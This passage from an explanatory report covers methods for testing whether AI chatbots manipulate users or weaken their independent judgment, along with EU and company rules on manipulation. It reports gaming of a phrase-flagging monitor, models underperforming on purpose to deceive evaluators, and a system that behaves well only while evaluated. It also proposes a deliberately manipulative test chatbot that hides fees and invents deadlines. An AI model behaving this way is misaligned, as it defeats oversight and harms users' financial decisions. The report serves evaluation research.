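| 0.034, as in eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 13,600 | 4,900 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. If only half of the chatbot group ever discusses the subject of interest, an effect of 0.36 shrinks to an average of 0.18, and the number needed rises from 121 to 485. Even the eight-week experiment, with 3,160 participants, was small for the effects it found. The width of its confidence interval implies that it had 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.05 or more.

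The pension team should choose a sample size that can detect the smallest harm that would matter, rather than the effect it expects. If that harm is 0.1 standard deviations, the team needs 1,570 people per group without a baseline measure. A company that hopes to show its chatbot is harmless needs the same number. If the chatbot has no effect, that sample gives an 80 percent chance that the 95 percent confidence interval will exclude a harm of 0.1 standard deviations.

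Yes-or-no outcomes need a different formula. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of people who believe a false claim, for example, researchers need about 290 people per group. They should always recruit extra people to allow for dropouts.

### Committing to a plan and reporting all of it

Researchers **preregister** a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan should name the main measure, the main control group, the rules for excluding participants, and the result that would count as a loss. The first fractions experiment showed that exclusion rules need particular care.

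The plan also limits selective reporting. If the team tests four independent measures at the 5 percent level and the chatbot affects none of them, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

or about one in five. The team can name one main measure in advance, or require each of the four to pass a stricter 1.25 percent test.

The report should then give both groups' averages, the confidence intervals and the number of dropouts for every measure. It should also state the exact model version and the instructions it ran under, since two releases with the same name can differ considerably in how persuasive they are.

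### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test has **construct validity** if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers check this by comparing the test's results with those of other tests. The results should agree with those from tests of the same thing, and agree less with those from tests of other things.

Suppose the team wants to use planted errors to measure how carefully members check advice. It also records whether members open the official fund documents, and it gives them a quiz on financial terms. These are two sets of results it might find:

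| Correlation between | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors and opening documents | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Catching errors and scoring well on the quiz | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Result 1 supports the test. Result 2 suggests that the test mostly measures financial knowledge, because members who already know the subject spot the errors without checking anything. The comparison works best between different kinds of measure, since two questionnaires on independent thinking may agree only because some people have a high opinion of themselves.

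Physical measurements have the same problem. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how unpredictably people's eyes move between parts of a screen, as a sign of mental effort. They acknowledge that the same eye movements can mean confusion, so they would also measure pupil size and activity in the front of the brain. Their proposal usefully separates how much work people hand over from how hard they think, but the extra measurements may not distinguish effort from confusion, because pupil size reflects arousal, which confusion could also raise.

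The team could also check the test by instructing one version of the chatbot to hide fees and invent deadlines, then letting members use it to advise an imaginary saver. If the measure of manipulation can't distinguish this version from an honest one, a good score for the company's chatbot means very little.

### Why a profile is safer than a single score

A company may want to combine the results into one "sovereignty score". In this invented example, each score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The example omits belief change because a larger change is neither better nor worse in itself.

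| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest influence | 90 | 60 |
| Checking | 40 | 70 |
| Unaided ability | 50 | 80 |
| Overall, with equal weights | 60 | 70 |
| Overall, with 60% of the weight on honest influence and 20% on each of the others | 72 | 66 |

Chatbot B scores higher with equal weights and chatbot A scores higher with the other weights, although neither chatbot has changed. An overall score also lets a strength in one area hide a failure in another. If a chatbot deceives members about fees, helping them get better at comparing funds does not make up for it. A regulator could instead set a minimum score for each measure. If a buyer needs a single ranking, the researchers should publish the weights and show whether reasonable changes to them would alter the ranking.

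An average over people can hide just as much. CFG argues that studies of social media find small, disputed average effects because they combine people with very different vulnerabilities and habits, and that governments that wait for the average to change will act too late. The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a chatbot lowers unaided ability by 0.5 standard deviations in 5 percent of users and has no effect on the rest. The average drop is 0.025 standard deviations, and a study would need about 25,000 people per group to detect it. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users in advance, 63 per group would be enough. But a harmless product would also produce an average near zero, so researchers still have to show that the vulnerable group exists. They should name the group before the study, because searching enough subgroups will eventually turn up one that seems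 to be harmed.

### Consent and deception

People can't give fully informed consent to an experiment that depends on hiding its purpose. If researchers tell participants which answers contain errors, they can no longer measure whether participants notice them. Researchers can still tell people beforehand that the AI may be inaccurate or try to persuade them, let them leave at any time, and explain everything at the end. They should also measure whether anyone still believes the false claims after the explanation.

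Researchers should limit deception according to the harm it could cause. The pension team can plant errors in advice to an imaginary saver, but not in advice about a member's own retirement. For some questions, no safe substitute exists. King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Researchers can't justify assigning a manipulative chatbot to people in a mental health crisis, so evidence on the people most at risk will have to come mainly from records of real conversations and experiments with milder risks.

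Evaluators can also randomise an improvement instead of a harm. If a company plans to make its chatbot disclose fees more clearly, it can first introduce the change to a random half of users. The comparison shows how much the old version was costing people, and nobody gets a worse product than they already had.

### When developers train towards the test

A test loses value when a developer trains a model to pass it. Suppose a model judge flags phrases such as "act now", and the developer rewards the chatbot for avoiding flags. If the share of flagged replies then falls from 9 percent to 1 percent, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the chatbot has stopped pressuring people or has switched to phrases the judge misses, such as "most people in your position have already decided".

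The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses part of this problem through commitments that developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can sign. It gives keeping test data out of training as an example of good practice. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories also agree not to train on outside evaluators' test conversations without permission. They must try to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose.

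Under these rules, a developer can still write similar questions and train on them. Evaluators can keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and compare test results with a random sample of ordinary conversations. Measuring people's decisions and abilities also helps, because a model can't improve those results just by avoiding certain phrases. As with DeliberationBench, no single measure should become the training target.

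### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

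The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions for the ban on manipulative techniques, all of which must hold. One is simply that someone sells or uses the system. The pension study could provide evidence on the other three:

| Condition | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The system uses a banned technique | Invented deadlines or hidden fees in its conversations |
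| The technique materially distorts behaviour | Members choose the company's funds more often than with an honest version, and fewer of them can name the fees |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | The extra fees members would pay before they retire |

None of the team's four measures covers the last condition, so it would also have to calculate what each member's choice costs.

The law sets no effect size above which persuasion becomes illegal. The European Commission asks whether a technique would substantially reduce an average person's ability to decide. This test comes from consumer law, where it doesn't require proof that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. Authorities can also consider specific individuals, which matters when a chatbot tailors its tactics to each user. To decide whether harm is significant, they consider factors such as its severity,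 how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

The ban applies even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then resumes the unwanted behaviour. An accidental false statement may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users and built in safeguards. An honest chatbot that gradually leaves its users less able to choose a fund alone would also fall outside it, because it uses no banned technique.

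### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. For each risk, developers must set their own measurable levels of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached.

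Evaluations under the code must be accurate in their own setting, relevant outside it, and reproducible. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator comes forward. The code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, too short for a three-month follow-up, so effects on lasting ability would have to be measured in studies after release. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office and signatories discussed in July 2026 how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

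In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a "critical capability level" for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm. The company sets "alert thresholds" that warn it when a model may be approaching this level. A model that reaches the level needs protection against theft and a documented safety case before public release.

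Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and attaches no number to "substantially", so an outsider can't tell whether the 15-point gap between Gemini and the information cards in the policy experiments comes close to qualifying. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework more broadly for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Vague wording prevents developers from training a model to stay just below a published number, but it also lets a company decide what counts as substantial after it has seen the results.

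In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was moving persuasion out of the framework it uses for severe risks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does list harmful manipulation as a risk, with examples such as election interference and influence operations.

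All these definitions concern manipulation on a large scale or with serious consequences. A company could comply with them all without testing whether its users check the AI's answers or can still manage without it.

### A checklist for published claims

Suppose the pension company advertises that 91 percent of members who used its chatbot felt in control of their decision. That may be true, but there is no control group, and people who wrote with a biased autocomplete also felt in control. Eight questions help to judge claims like this one:

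- Which definition of independent thinking did the researchers test, and did they decide in advance what would count as a loss?
- What did the control group do, and does that match the decision at hand?
- Did the researchers measure what happened to people, or only how the AI behaved?
- Did they test people without the AI, and again after a delay?
- How large is the effect in its original units, and how wide is the confidence interval? If they found no effect, how large a harm can they rule out?
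- How similar are the participants, the task and the model version to the case in question?
- Did they report each measure separately, and look at the people most likely to suffer harm?
- Who paid for the study, could the developer have trained the model on the test, and has anyone independent repeated it?
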